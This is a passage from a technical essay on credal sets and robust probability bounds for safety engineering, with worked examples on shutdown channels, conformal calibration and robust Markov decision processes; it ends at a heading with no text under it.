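If the data are independent draws from one distribution, statisticians can calculate a radius at which the ball around the data contains that distribution with, say, 95 per cent confidence. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the worst-case expected loss is then at least the true expected loss with the same confidence. The guarantee holds for every decision at once, including one that engineers chose using the same data. This matters because the design that performs best on a sample often does so partly by luck, in which case its sample performance overstates how well it will do.

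Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) based early guarantees for Wasserstein balls on a theorem by Fournier and Guillin, which assumes that extreme values are sufficiently rare. With more than two uncertain quantities, the ball's radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of quantities. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much if the uncertain quantities are ten sensor readings. This rate is essentially the best possible for a ball that has to contain the true distribution.

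With finitely many outcomes, the rate is better. Subramanyam and colleagues prove that the following radius is large enough for a confidence of 1 − β:

```
r = D √( (K ln(n + 1) + ln(1/β)) / 2n )
```

K is the number of possible outcomes and D is the largest distance between any two of them. For the two channels, K is 4 and D is 2. After 5,000 demands on which neither channel failed, the radius for 95 per cent confidence is 0.12, so the upper probability of a joint failure is 6 per cent. Counting joint failures directly gives 0.06 per cent from the same record. Engineers would need about 36 million demands without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 1,000, compared with 3,000 if they counted. A system of 20 components has over a million joint outcomes, which makes the radius even larger.

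These bounds are loose because the ball must contain the true distribution, so that the guarantee holds for every possible loss. Later results achieve faster rates by proving weaker guarantees. Kuhn and colleagues describe work on linear prediction models, where the loss depends on the data only through a single weighted sum. The radius can then shrink in proportion to 1/√n in any dimension, so halving it takes only four times as much data. Duchi and Namkoong (2019) and Gao (2023) obtained the same rate for broader classes of loss, using chi-squared and Wasserstein balls respectively. They show that, with high confidence, a bound based on the ball is at least the true expected loss for every decision in a class of limited complexity, without showing that the ball contains the true distribution. If a regulator later changes the definition of failure, the new loss may fall outside that class,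 and engineers would have to establish the guarantee again.

Some guarantees for divergence balls hold only in the limit of unlimited data, which makes them unreliable for rare failures. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has a 61 per cent chance of completing 5,000 demands without failing. A chi-squared ball around that failure-free record gives an upper bound of zero on the probability of failure, so the bound is wrong more than half the time, whatever its confidence level in the limit.

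### Combining several sources

Engineers usually have more than one source of evidence. They can build a set of distributions from each source and keep only the distributions that belong to every set. If each of two sets contains the true distribution with 97.5 per cent confidence, their intersection contains it with at least 95 per cent confidence.

As before, if engineers know only that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, there could be up to 1,000 joint failures per million demands. Suppose they also have grounds to believe that the true distribution is within 0.0005 of the independence model in total variation. This second constraint alone allows up to 501 joint failures per million, and the two together allow only 251. With the channels' separate failure rates fixed, every extra joint failure means one fewer failure of A alone and one fewer of B alone, so it uses up twice as much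 of the permitted distance as it would if those rates could vary.

Şen and colleagues study such intersections for any number of sources. Exact methods for Wasserstein balls must consider every combination of one record from each source, so three sources with 1,000 records each produce a billion combinations. Rychener and colleagues proved in 2026 that even checking whether the sets have any distribution in common is NP-hard in general. Şen and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the worst case, using a separate calculation for each source and a few constraints that link them. The bound is sound but may exceed the exact worst case. When they trained a classifier on noisy averages and histograms, combining the sets roughly halved the gap to the best achievable performance, compared with using one set.

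### When the deployment differs from the data

A radius calculated from a sample accounts only for sampling error, the chance that the recorded demands were unrepresentative of the process that produced them. It does not protect against a change in that process. In the ageing plant described earlier, difficult demands rise from one in 100 to five in 100, and joint failures from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. As engineers add data from before the change, the radius shrinks towards zero and the bound settles at the old rate, so they become more confident in the wrong figure.

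Şen and colleagues recommend matching the ball to the flaw in the data. They suggest a total variation ball for samples that contain outliers, with a radius based on the share of outliers. For samples from a shifted distribution, they suggest a form of Wasserstein ball with a radius based on the size of the shift, which engineers still have to know. One recent method they review, from Keehan and colleagues (2025), gives older samples less weight to allow for gradual drift. This helps once the drift has begun to show in the data, but it cannot reveal a change that starts on the day of deployment. If engineers have some data from the new setting, they can estimate the shift, though they are least likely to see the part that involves rare failures.

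Enlarging the radius to allow for a shift also loosens the bound. In the example, the new distribution differs from the old one by 0.0076 in total variation. A ball of that radius contains the new distribution, but its worst case is 7,700 joint failures per million demands, about 15 times the new rate, because it also includes distributions in which every changed demand becomes a joint failure. If engineers know how often both channels fail on difficult demands, and can show that at most five demands in 100 will be difficult, they can bound the joint failure rate at one in 2,000 without using a ball.

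## Where does the set come from, and can it be tested?

The main objection to safety bounds from credal sets is that a credal set is itself a model. Someone has to decide which distributions to include, and if they leave out the true distribution, the bound can be as wrong as one based on a single distribution.

The usual reply is that a set is a weaker assumption than any single distribution in it. This is logically correct, since a set can contain the truth when the nominal model is wrong. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* that a set is never further from the truth than any of its members, however distance is measured, because its distance is that of its nearest member. But a closer model can still give a false bound. The earlier set, which allows a range of failure rates but assumes independent channels, is only about half as far in total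 variation from the plant with difficult demands as the original independence model is. Its bound on joint failures is still 25 times too low.

Whether a set is wide enough depends on which assumptions it leaves out. If engineers assume only that each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, the bound on joint failure is also one in 1,000. If the channels really fail once in 700 demands, the joint failure rate can exceed this bound by at most 43 per cent. If engineers also assume independence, their estimate falls to one in a million, and the true rate can be a thousand times higher if the channels are dependent. The set is therefore wide enough when someone has checked the remaining constraints and a small error in them causes only a small error in the bound.

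### Experts, physical limits and samples

Engineers often ask experts for intervals, such as a range for how often B fails when A has failed. The interval contains the truth only if the expert knows enough and is not overconfident. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to give intervals that are too narrow. An examiner can test an expert on questions with known answers. If the expert's 90 per cent intervals contain only 10 of 20 answers, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since someone whose intervals were right 90 per cent of the time would do that badly about seven times in a million. A perfect score shows with 95 per cent confidence only that more than 86 per cent of the expert's intervals would contain the answer. The questions tend to concern common events, such as pump failures, because nobody knows the answers for very rare ones.

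Physical limits restrict which outcomes are possible. If a vessel fails at 20 bar and its pump cannot exceed 15 bar, the pump alone cannot burst it. The set contains the truth if the pump's limit holds and nothing else, such as a fire, can raise the pressure. Engineers can test the pump without waiting for a vessel to burst, but they may overlook another source of pressure. If the limits still allow failure, engineers also need data on how often it happens.

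A statistical confidence region contains the truth with a stated probability if the data are independent draws from the right process and the form of the model is correct. Statisticians can check this in simulations, where they know the truth. The stated probability often relies on a large-sample approximation, which can be poor for rare failures. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car on a map where each hazardous square causes a crash with probability 0.1. For each square, the set contains every crash probability that makes the observations at least 0.15 times as likely as the best-fitting value does. In large samples, such a set contains the truth about 95 per cent of the time. With 20 observations, it does so only 87 per cent of the time. Most of the misses understate the risk, because there is a 12 per cent chance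 of seeing no crash in 20 observations, and the highest probability in the set is then 0.09, below the true value of 0.1.

### Disagreement among trained networks

Neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points often disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Several methods use this disagreement to build a credal set. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, train image classifiers that give a lower and an upper probability for each class. Training fits the upper probabilities to all the examples, but the lower probabilities only to the half of each batch with the largest errors, to imitate a future in which such examples are more common. Averaging the bounds from five networks gives the final set.

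Wang and colleagues compared this with averaging five ordinary networks. Accuracy rose from 93.3 to 93.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and from 75.8 to 79.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. They also measured how often a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This rose from 90 to 97 per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, and from 65 to 68 per cent on a harder test with ImageNet photographs.

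These tests do not check whether the sets contain the true probabilities. The detection figure depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the images, so halving every score would not change it. When Wang and colleagues fitted the lower probabilities to the worst 97 per cent of each batch instead of the worst half, the average uncertainty on CIFAR-10 fell by a factor of 16, but detection improved slightly.

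Averaging can also exclude the true value. Suppose four networks put a failure probability between 0 and 0.1 per cent, and the fifth puts it between 1 and 5 per cent. The average upper bound is about 1.1 per cent, so the averaged range would exclude a true value of 3 per cent, even though the fifth network's range includes it. Wang and colleagues leave coverage guarantees, which would state how often the sets contain the truth, to future work.

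Credal Bayesian deep learning keeps the networks' predictions separate. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. The user chooses several priors for the weights and several likelihoods, which can correspond to different network designs, and computes a posterior for each combination of prior and likelihood. Each posterior gives a predictive distribution for a new input, and the credal set contains these distributions and all their mixtures.

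Caprio and colleagues note that if the initial sets contain the true prior and likelihood, the final set of posteriors contains the true posterior. They call these conditions either strong assumptions or very hard to verify. Exact posteriors also require too much computation, so the method replaces each with a simpler distribution. Different posteriors can get the same replacement, which makes the set too small.

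Caprio and colleagues tested four networks of the same design on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, their measure of doubt about the distribution generally rose as the corruption became more severe. On handwritten digits it sometimes fell, for example from 0.20 to 0.12 as they rescaled the digits more severely. Löhr and colleagues tested a version with ten networks trained on images of blood cells. In nearly every comparison, these networks gave blood cells a higher uncertainty score than retinal scans, which they had not been trained on. Several other ensemble methods also did much worse than guessing on this test. Like the two channels built by separate teams, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Their predictions then agree, which makes the set too narrow for the inputs they get wrong.

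Löhr and colleagues instead measure how much training data resembles the new input. Their method compares the network's internal representation of the input with those of the training examples, adds up the similarities for each class, and treats the totals as counts. It then builds a likelihood set, like those in the previous section, with radius ln(1/α)/e, where e is the total count and α is the lowest relative likelihood allowed. If nothing in the training data resembles the input, e is close to zero and the set contains nearly every distribution. On the medical images, this method ranked the unfamiliar image as more uncertain in 91 to nearly 100 per cent of comparisons.

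However, most of these experiments use α = 0.95, which is not a 95 per cent confidence level. With plenty of independent data on a single probability, a set with this threshold contains the true value only about 25 per cent of the time. If 100 similar examples include no failures, the set's upper failure probability is 0.05 per cent, whereas the usual 95 per cent confidence bound is about 3 per cent. Löhr and colleagues compare their sets with the distributions of human labels on CIFAR-10, but leave open whether the method can offer a formal guarantee.

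### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* sets the width by measuring how wrong a predictor is on examples kept out of its training. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, apply it to credal sets as follows:

1. Collect examples labelled with probability distributions over the possible answers. These usually come from asking many people to label each example.
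2. Train a network to predict the distributions, but keep n examples for calibration.
3. Give each calibration example a score for how far the prediction is from the labelled distribution, such as the total variation distance.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is now the acceptable share of misses.
5. For a new input, include every distribution within distance q of the network's prediction.

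With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, q is the 95th lowest score. The set then contains the new example's distribution with a probability of at least 95 per cent, however bad the network is, although a bad network produces high scores and therefore wide sets. The proof requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95.

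Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which many people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Across ten random splits of the data, average coverage met or exceeded the target for miss rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. But the sets could be wide; at a miss rate of 20 per cent, those for three sample sentence pairs contained between 6 and 47 per cent of all possible distributions, depending on the pair and the score.

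The guarantee covers the distribution of the annotators' combined opinions, which may differ from the true distribution, as Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Javanmardi and colleagues extend it to the true distribution if label errors change a score by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method calibrates with a miss rate of (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to q. If α is 10 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, the stricter miss rate is 5.3 per cent. How to choose ε and δ in general remains an open problem.

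Labelling is harder for a shutdown system, because a test shows whether a channel failed on a demand but not how likely it was to fail. To estimate a failure probability of one in 1,000 for each calibration demand, engineers would have to repeat every demand thousands of times.

Conformal coverage is also an average over all inputs. If one demand in 100 is difficult, the sets could miss the truth on every difficult demand and still have 99 per cent coverage. When a set misses the truth, the failure probability could be as high as 1, so 95 per cent coverage cannot by itself support a safety bound below 5 per cent. Lowering α to one in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration examples, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the sorted list.

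Deployment can break exchangeability. If the sets miss on every difficult demand and no others, their coverage drops from 99 to 95 per cent when the plant ages and difficult demands rise from one in 100 to five in 100.

### Validity without a prior

Possibilistic inferential models, Martin's remedy for false confidence, take their guarantee from a statistical model instead of calibration examples. For each possible value θ of the unknown quantity, Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, defines

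```
π(θ) = P_θ( R(Z, θ) ≤ R(z, θ) )
```

Here z is the observed data, Z is the data that might have occurred if θ were the true value, and R is the likelihood of θ divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting value. So π(θ) is the probability, if θ is true, of getting data that fit θ no better than the observed data do. The upper probability of a claim is the largest π(θ) among the values of θ that make the claim true.

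The method is *valid*, which means that the probability of a true claim getting an upper probability of α or less is at most α. This holds for every sample size and every α, even for claims chosen after seeing the data. After 5,000 demands without a failure, for example, the claim that the failure rate is at least one in 1,000 has an upper probability of 0.74 per cent. If the rate is exactly one in 1,000, a record with no failures has a probability of 0.67 per cent, and records with 14 or more failures, which fit that rate even worse, add 0.07 per cent.

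Validity describes how the method performs over all the systems tested, including those that fail the test. Of 1,000 systems that each fail on average once in 1,000 demands, about seven would complete 5,000 demands without failing. For each of these seven, the method would give the true claim an upper probability of only 0.74 per cent. If a regulator sees only systems with clean records, the share of bad ones among them could be much higher than 0.74 per cent, depending on how common bad systems were before testing.

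Martin notes that vacuous bounds of 0 and 1 are always valid, so a useful method must also learn from the data. The guarantee assumes that the statistical model is right for some value of θ, so it offers no protection if engineers wrongly use the independence model.

### Doubt about probabilities and severity of outcomes

Even when a set contains the truth, its worst expected loss can make a rare disaster look tolerable, because the average also includes many good outcomes. Löhr and colleagues therefore separate doubt about the distribution from severity in the tail. In their method, α controls the size of the credal set and a second parameter, τ, controls how much of the tail counts. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share τ of outcomes. Suppose a failure costs 100, and its probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent:

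| | Failure probability 0.1% | Failure probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes | 2 | 20 |

The columns differ because of doubt about the probability, and the rows differ in the weight given to severe outcomes. Löhr and colleagues choose the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss above a threshold, which they usually set using held-out data. When τ = 1, this is the gamma-maximin rule. When α = 1, the set shrinks to a single estimate and the rule minimises CVaR.

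CVaR alone does not protect against an outcome whose probability is wrongly estimated as zero. It equals the worst expected loss over distributions that make no outcome more than 1/τ times as likely as the estimate does. This limit is the cap on density ratios from the previous section, so every distribution in the set also gives that outcome probability zero.

In the driving simulation, a short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash 27 per cent of the time, while a longer detour is safe. A planner that used CVaR with a single estimate took the short route as long as the data contained no crash. The planner with credal sets never crashed, whether it had 1 or 50 observations of each hazardous square. But it also had 1,000 crash-free observations of every ordinary square, and its worst-case crash probability on the detour was still 4.6 per cent. With much less data on the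 ordinary squares, the detour would no longer have looked safer.

In a simulation of hospital triage, the training data contained only about six cases of an unusual form of sepsis. The credal method reduced the average loss on the worst 10 per cent of decisions from 10.2 to 6.7 compared with acting on a single estimate, but raised the overall average loss from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to a single estimate, or to sets from an ensemble, also reduced the worst losses, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care and roughly tripled the average loss. With 30 cases of the unusual form, the ensemble did about as well as the credal method.

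### Tests that can refute a set

Martin describes a way to test a model's predictions, known as *Cournot's principle*. If someone names in advance an event that the model gives practically no chance, and the event happens, the model must be wrong. An event can refute a credal set only if its *upper* probability is tiny, which means that every member of the set gives it almost no chance. No observation can refute the vacuous set, because it gives every possible event an upper probability of 1. Passing a test is therefore evidence for a set only if the set could have failed it.

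Suppose a set implies at most one joint failure per million demands. Engineers want a test that has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting this claim if it is true, and a 95 per cent chance of rejecting it if the real rate is a given higher value:

| Real joint failure rate | Demands needed | Joint failures that refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 or more |
| 1 in 100,000 | 630,000 | 3 or more |
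| 1 in 500,000 | 16 million | 23 or more |

Even if the claim is wrong by a factor of 100, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 demands will produce no joint failure. A plant with ten demands a year would take 3,000 years to reach the 30,000 demands in the top row.

Engineers can do much better by testing a consequence of the set that concerns more common events. For example, they may be able to take the 1,000 demands that A failed in the separate tests and replay them on B. In the plant with difficult demands, B fails on one in ten of these, so 29 replays give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail at least once. If A and B failed independently, that chance would be about 3 per cent. The replays would not reveal a shared cause that was absent from the original tests, such as a flood.

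Engineers can also check conformal coverage during deployment by labelling new cases. If the target is 95 per cent, 10 or more misses in 100 new cases are enough to reject the claim that coverage meets it, at the 5 per cent level. This check would almost always detect a drop in coverage to 80 per cent. But if the sets fail only on a kind of case that occurs once in 1,000, the sample has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case.

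## What happens to the bounds over many steps?

The sets so far have mostly described a single demand. A controller that adjusts a valve once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year, and a claim about the whole year relies on the model for every one. Suppose engineers give each step its own set of distributions and, whatever has happened so far, the next set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that all n sets contain the true distributions for their steps is a product of n such conditional probabilities, so it is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

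| Steps | Guaranteed coverage, ε = 1 in 1,000 | Guaranteed coverage, ε = 1 in a million | ε needed for 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 37% | 1 in 100 million |
| 31.5 million | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1 in 3 billion |

As with a single set, engineers have to add the probability of a miss to the worst case. If that worst case is one failure in a million over 10,000 steps, and ε is also one in a million, the overall bound is about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from doubt about the model. The same arithmetic applies to a model that is slightly wrong at every step. If its distribution for the next state is always within ε of the true one in total variation, we can imagine running the model and the real system side by side so that they agree at each step with a probability of at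 least 1 − ε.

Conformal calibration does not supply a suitable ε, because a controller's next input depends on its last action, so its inputs are not exchangeable.

Confidence in a guarantee need not fall as the number of steps grows if the same unknown probabilities govern every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) uses a system's recorded history to build a confidence region that contains all its unknown parameters at once with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. If the region contains the true parameters, it does so at every step, so the guarantee holds with 95 per cent confidence however long the system runs. Uncertainty still grows with the number of unknowns. With 1,000 unknown distributions, engineers can get 95 per cent confidence overall by estimating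 each with 99.995 per cent confidence. For a failure that has never occurred in n trials, this raises the upper bound on its probability from about 3/n to about 10/n. The argument fails if the parameters drift, as they do in the ageing plant.

### Imprecise Markov chains

In a *Markov chain*, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. A transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each state. An *imprecise Markov chain* replaces the matrix with a set of matrices, which Škulj explains can mean any of the following:

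- One matrix in the set governs every step, but nobody knows which.
- The matrix may change from step to step, but the choice does not depend on earlier states.
- The distribution of the next state may depend on the whole history, as long as it is one that the set allows for the current state.

Each reading allows every process the previous one allows, so the upper probability of failure never falls from one reading to the next. The third reading suits an environment that reacts to the system, like the drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

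For a simple machine, all three can give the same answer. If a working machine's probability of failing at each step is between one in a million and one in 100,000, its probability of failing within 10,000 steps is between 1 and 9.5 per cent. The worst case uses the higher rate at every step, so allowing the rate to change makes no difference.

### The robust Bellman equation

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a Markov chain with actions. It is the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In a *robust MDP*, each pair of state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions for the next state.

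Let u_k(s) be the lowest upper probability of failure within k steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 if the system has already failed, and u₀ is 0 in every other state. For those other states,

```
u_k(s) = min over a of  max over p in P(s, a) of  Σ p(s′) u_(k−1)(s′)
```

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Engineers compute the values for one step, use these to compute the values for two steps, and so on. The work grows linearly with the number of steps, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

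Reinforcement learning usually maximises rewards instead. If r is the reward for a transition, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the best worst-case total v(s) satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

```
v(s) = max over a of  min over p in P(s, a) of  Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]
```

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that this equation has exactly one solution. Engineers can approximate it by starting from any guess for v and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so if γ is 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error to 1 per cent of its initial size.

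Each round requires the worst distribution in every P(s, a). This is easy in an *interval MDP*, which gives each transition a lower and an upper probability. Suppose a pump is about to run for another day:

| Next state | Allowed probability | Chance of later failure | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.001 to 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Worn | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Good | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.918 |

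To find the last column, order the next states from worst to best and give each its lower probability. These add up to 0.911, which leaves 0.089 to distribute. Raise the worst state to its upper limit, then the next worst, until nothing is left. "Failed" takes 0.001, "worn" takes 0.07, and "good" gets the remaining 0.018. The upper probability of failure is then

```
0.002 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.918 × 0.001 = 0.0045
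```

No other allowed distribution is worse, because any change would have to move probability from a worse state to a better one. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for this calculation. For other kinds of set, engineers can use distributionally robust optimization. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) allows moment sets and Wasserstein balls at each state, and reduces the whole problem to a sequence of one-stage convex problems.

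### Rectangular sets

The Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. A set is *rectangular* if it allows this. More precisely, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) calls a set *(s, a)-rectangular* if the distribution for each state and action can vary independently. In an *s-rectangular* set, the distributions for different states can vary independently, but those for different actions in the same state may be linked.

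Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, describe a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the robot stays where it is if a move fails. Consider the chance that the first move succeeds and the second fails:

```
same unknown probability for both moves:   p (1 − p)    ≤  0.6 × 0.4  =  0.24
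probability may change between moves:      p₁ (1 − p₂)  ≤  0.9 × 0.4  =  0.36
```

If the probability of success may change between moves, the worst combination is a high chance of success followed by a low one, which a fixed probability rules out. The relative gap between the bounds widens over longer sequences. The chance that ten moves alternately succeed and fail is at most 0.08 per cent if the probability is fixed, and 0.6 per cent if it may change. But the bounds are equal for other events, such as the robot not reaching its goal in two moves. The chance of that is at most 64 per cent, because the worst probability of success is 60 per cent for each move.

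The bound can be 0.36 even if nothing changes over time. The robot makes its second move from a different position, where the floor may be more slippery. If each position has its own fixed probability of success, that probability can be 0.9 at the first position and 0.6 at the second.

For a safety claim, the rectangular set is the better default. It includes the processes with a single fixed probability, so 0.36 is a sound bound whether or not the probability changes between moves. The 0.24 bound does not hold if the floor gets wet between the moves. To use the lower figure, engineers need evidence that the probability is the same for both moves. They might have such evidence for a manufacturing defect that affects every move equally, but they are unlikely to have it for wear or weather.

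Grand-Clément gives an example in which the worst case depends heavily on whether the probabilities may change over time. A system has two positions and earns 1 each time it stays where it is. In each matrix in the set, the probability of being in the first position next is the same from both positions, so the set is not rectangular. If that probability may change at each step, the worst case always sends the system to the other position, and it earns nothing. If the probability is fixed and γ is 0.9, the system earns at least about 5 out of a possible 10. With a rectangular set, the worst case for a policy that depends only on the current state is the same whether or not the probabilities may change over time.

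Allowing change also removes the benefit of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, only one of two actions leads to a reward, and the player doesn't know which. If the rule is the same in every round, the player can choose at random in the first round, learn from the result, and be right from then on, for an expected 9.5 rewards over ten rounds. If the rule may change every round, past results don't help, and the most the player can guarantee is an average of 5. Engineers who allow for arbitrary change will therefore get the same bound after a thousand successful runs as before the first, unless they also use the data to narrow the set.

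### What rectangularity does for computation

Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) proved that the main results of dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the Bellman equation, carry over to rectangular sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) used relative-entropy sets and found that the calculation had the same worst-case complexity as for an ordinary MDP. Journal versions of both followed in 2005. Wiesemann and colleagues later showed that the problem is NP-hard without rectangularity, meaning that no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

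| Set of distributions | Best policy | Can any policy guarantee a given value? |
|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | One fixed action in each state | In NP, and solvable in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor |
| s-rectangular and convex | May have to choose actions at random | In PSPACE |
| General | May have to depend on the history | NP-hard |

The first two results in the last column are Pérez's, for sets described by linear inequalities. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if it can solve the problem, perhaps slowly, with a polynomial amount of memory. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, the proposed solution is a policy, which a computer can check by solving a single linear program for the policy's worst case. Pérez also shows that a polynomial-time method working for every discount factor would settle a long-standing open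 question about parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph.

For a general set, even finding the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a token that moves around a network and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. The set contains every transition matrix that uses only the network's links and in which the probabilities into each point add up to 1, as do those out of it. The requirement on incoming probabilities means that the rows of the matrix can't be chosen separately and that the token's average return time can't exceed the number of points. The token earns the lowest possible amount exactly when some route visits every point once before returning to the start. Deciding whether a network has such a route is a classic NP-hard problem.

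Grand-Clément also proves the converse, that if the Bellman equation gives the correct worst case for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor, then the set must be s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. Engineers whose set fails this condition can still get a sound bound by enlarging it to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the robot, this means accepting a bound of 0.36 instead of 0.24.

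Liell-Cock and Staton instead find the robot's possible outcomes by trying every combination of extreme probabilities. With three positions and two moves, there are four combinations. If the robot can also move backwards, there are 16. In general, k unknown probabilities require 2ᵏ calculations, so 30 unknowns would require about a billion. They also offer a method based on interval arithmetic that needs only one pass, but its bounds may be loose.

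### Plans that fail after an observation

When a set is not rectangular, the plan with the best worst case beforehand may no longer look best after an observation, which is called *dynamic inconsistency*. Suppose a plant faces equal numbers of type A and type B demands. The temperature of its cooling water, q, is unknown and ranges from 0 (cold) to 1 (warm). On type A demands, the plant fails 10q times in 1,000. On type B demands, the operator can use pump X, which fails 6 times in 1,000 at any temperature, or pump Y, which works poorly in cold water and fails 10(1 − q) times in 1,000.

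| Pump used on type B demands | Failures per 1,000 demands, cold | Failures per 1,000 demands, warm | Worst case over all demands | Worst case on type B demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Before a demand arrives, pump Y has the better worst case, because it does well in warm water, when type A demands are most dangerous. The two risks offset each other exactly, so with it the plant fails 5 times in 1,000 at any temperature. When a type B demand arrives, the operator updates each distribution in the set and recalculates. Type A failures no longer enter the calculation, so pump Y no longer works as a hedge, and its worst case of 10 is higher than pump X's 6. An operator who follows gamma-maximin at each stage therefore plans to use pump Y but always switches to pump X. This gives the plant a worst case of 8 failures in 1,000, rather than the 5 stated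 in its safety case.

Grand-Clément gives an example with the same structure. When the system is equally likely to start in either of two states, the best plan for one of those states is to choose between two actions at random, but when the system is known to start in that state, the best plan always takes the same action.

Engineers could commit to pump Y in advance, for example by wiring it in. This keeps the bound at 5 failures in 1,000, but the operator must accept up to 10 on type B demands when a pump with a limit of 6 is available. The bound also assumes that the water temperature is the same for both types of demand. If type A demands occur in summer and type B demands in winter, pump Y could fail 10 times in 1,000 overall.

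Like Sahlin and Weirich's forward-looking bettor, planners could instead predict that the operator will switch. They would then state the correct bound of 8 but also have a reason to remove pump X, since the bound falls to 5 without it. They would be better off with fewer options, like the bettor who pays not to see a coin because of dilation.

A rectangular set lets the temperature differ between the two types of demand. The worst case over all demands is then 8 with pump X and 10 with pump Y, so pump X is best both before and after the observation. Nobody has a reason to break the plan or to remove a pump, and the Bellman equation gives the right answer. The bound is 60 per cent higher than with a commitment to pump Y under the original set, because the rectangular set does not reflect how the two risks offset each other.

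An operator can also keep counting the risk from demands that did not occur, as in the infra-Bayesian update, and so still prefer pump Y after the observation.

The choice of remedy depends partly on the claim. Committing to pump Y is justified if the regulator's limit covers all demands together and engineers can show that the temperature is shared. A limit of 8 in 1,000 on type B demands alone would rule out pump Y, however well it hedges.

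### Staying safe indefinitely

A bound that adds up risks over time eventually becomes useless if every step carries some risk. Engineers can avoid this if they can show that every next state the model considers possible is safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, apply this idea to a controller that has to learn about its environment without ever breaking a safety constraint. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, with no probabilities. A *feasible zone* is a collection of state–action pairs that satisfies two conditions:

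- Every state in the zone meets the safety constraint.
- Every possible next state also has at least one action in the zone.

A controller that starts in the zone and takes only the actions allowed there will never leave it. Here ε is zero, so (1 − ε)ⁿ stays at 1 for any number of steps n.

The controller collects data inside the zone and uses them to rule out some of the possible next states outside it. This requires a known limit on how quickly the environment's response can change from one state or action to another. Ruling out possibilities can enlarge the zone, which lets the controller collect data from a larger area. The process stops when new data no longer enlarge the zone. Finding the smallest sets of possible next states that the data justify is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues rule out only the possibilities that fail a simpler test. The resulting sets can be larger than necessary,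 but they are still sound.

In tests on small, classic control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, the method violated no constraints and stopped expanding the zone after a few rounds. The guarantee requires the true next state to be in the model's set for every state and action. If the environment responds more abruptly than the assumed limit, the controller may rule out a dangerous state that is possible. The method also treats the environment as deterministic. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no bounded set contains every possible next state, and engineers have to return to probabilities that accumulate over time.

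## How conservative are the bounds, and which can be computed?

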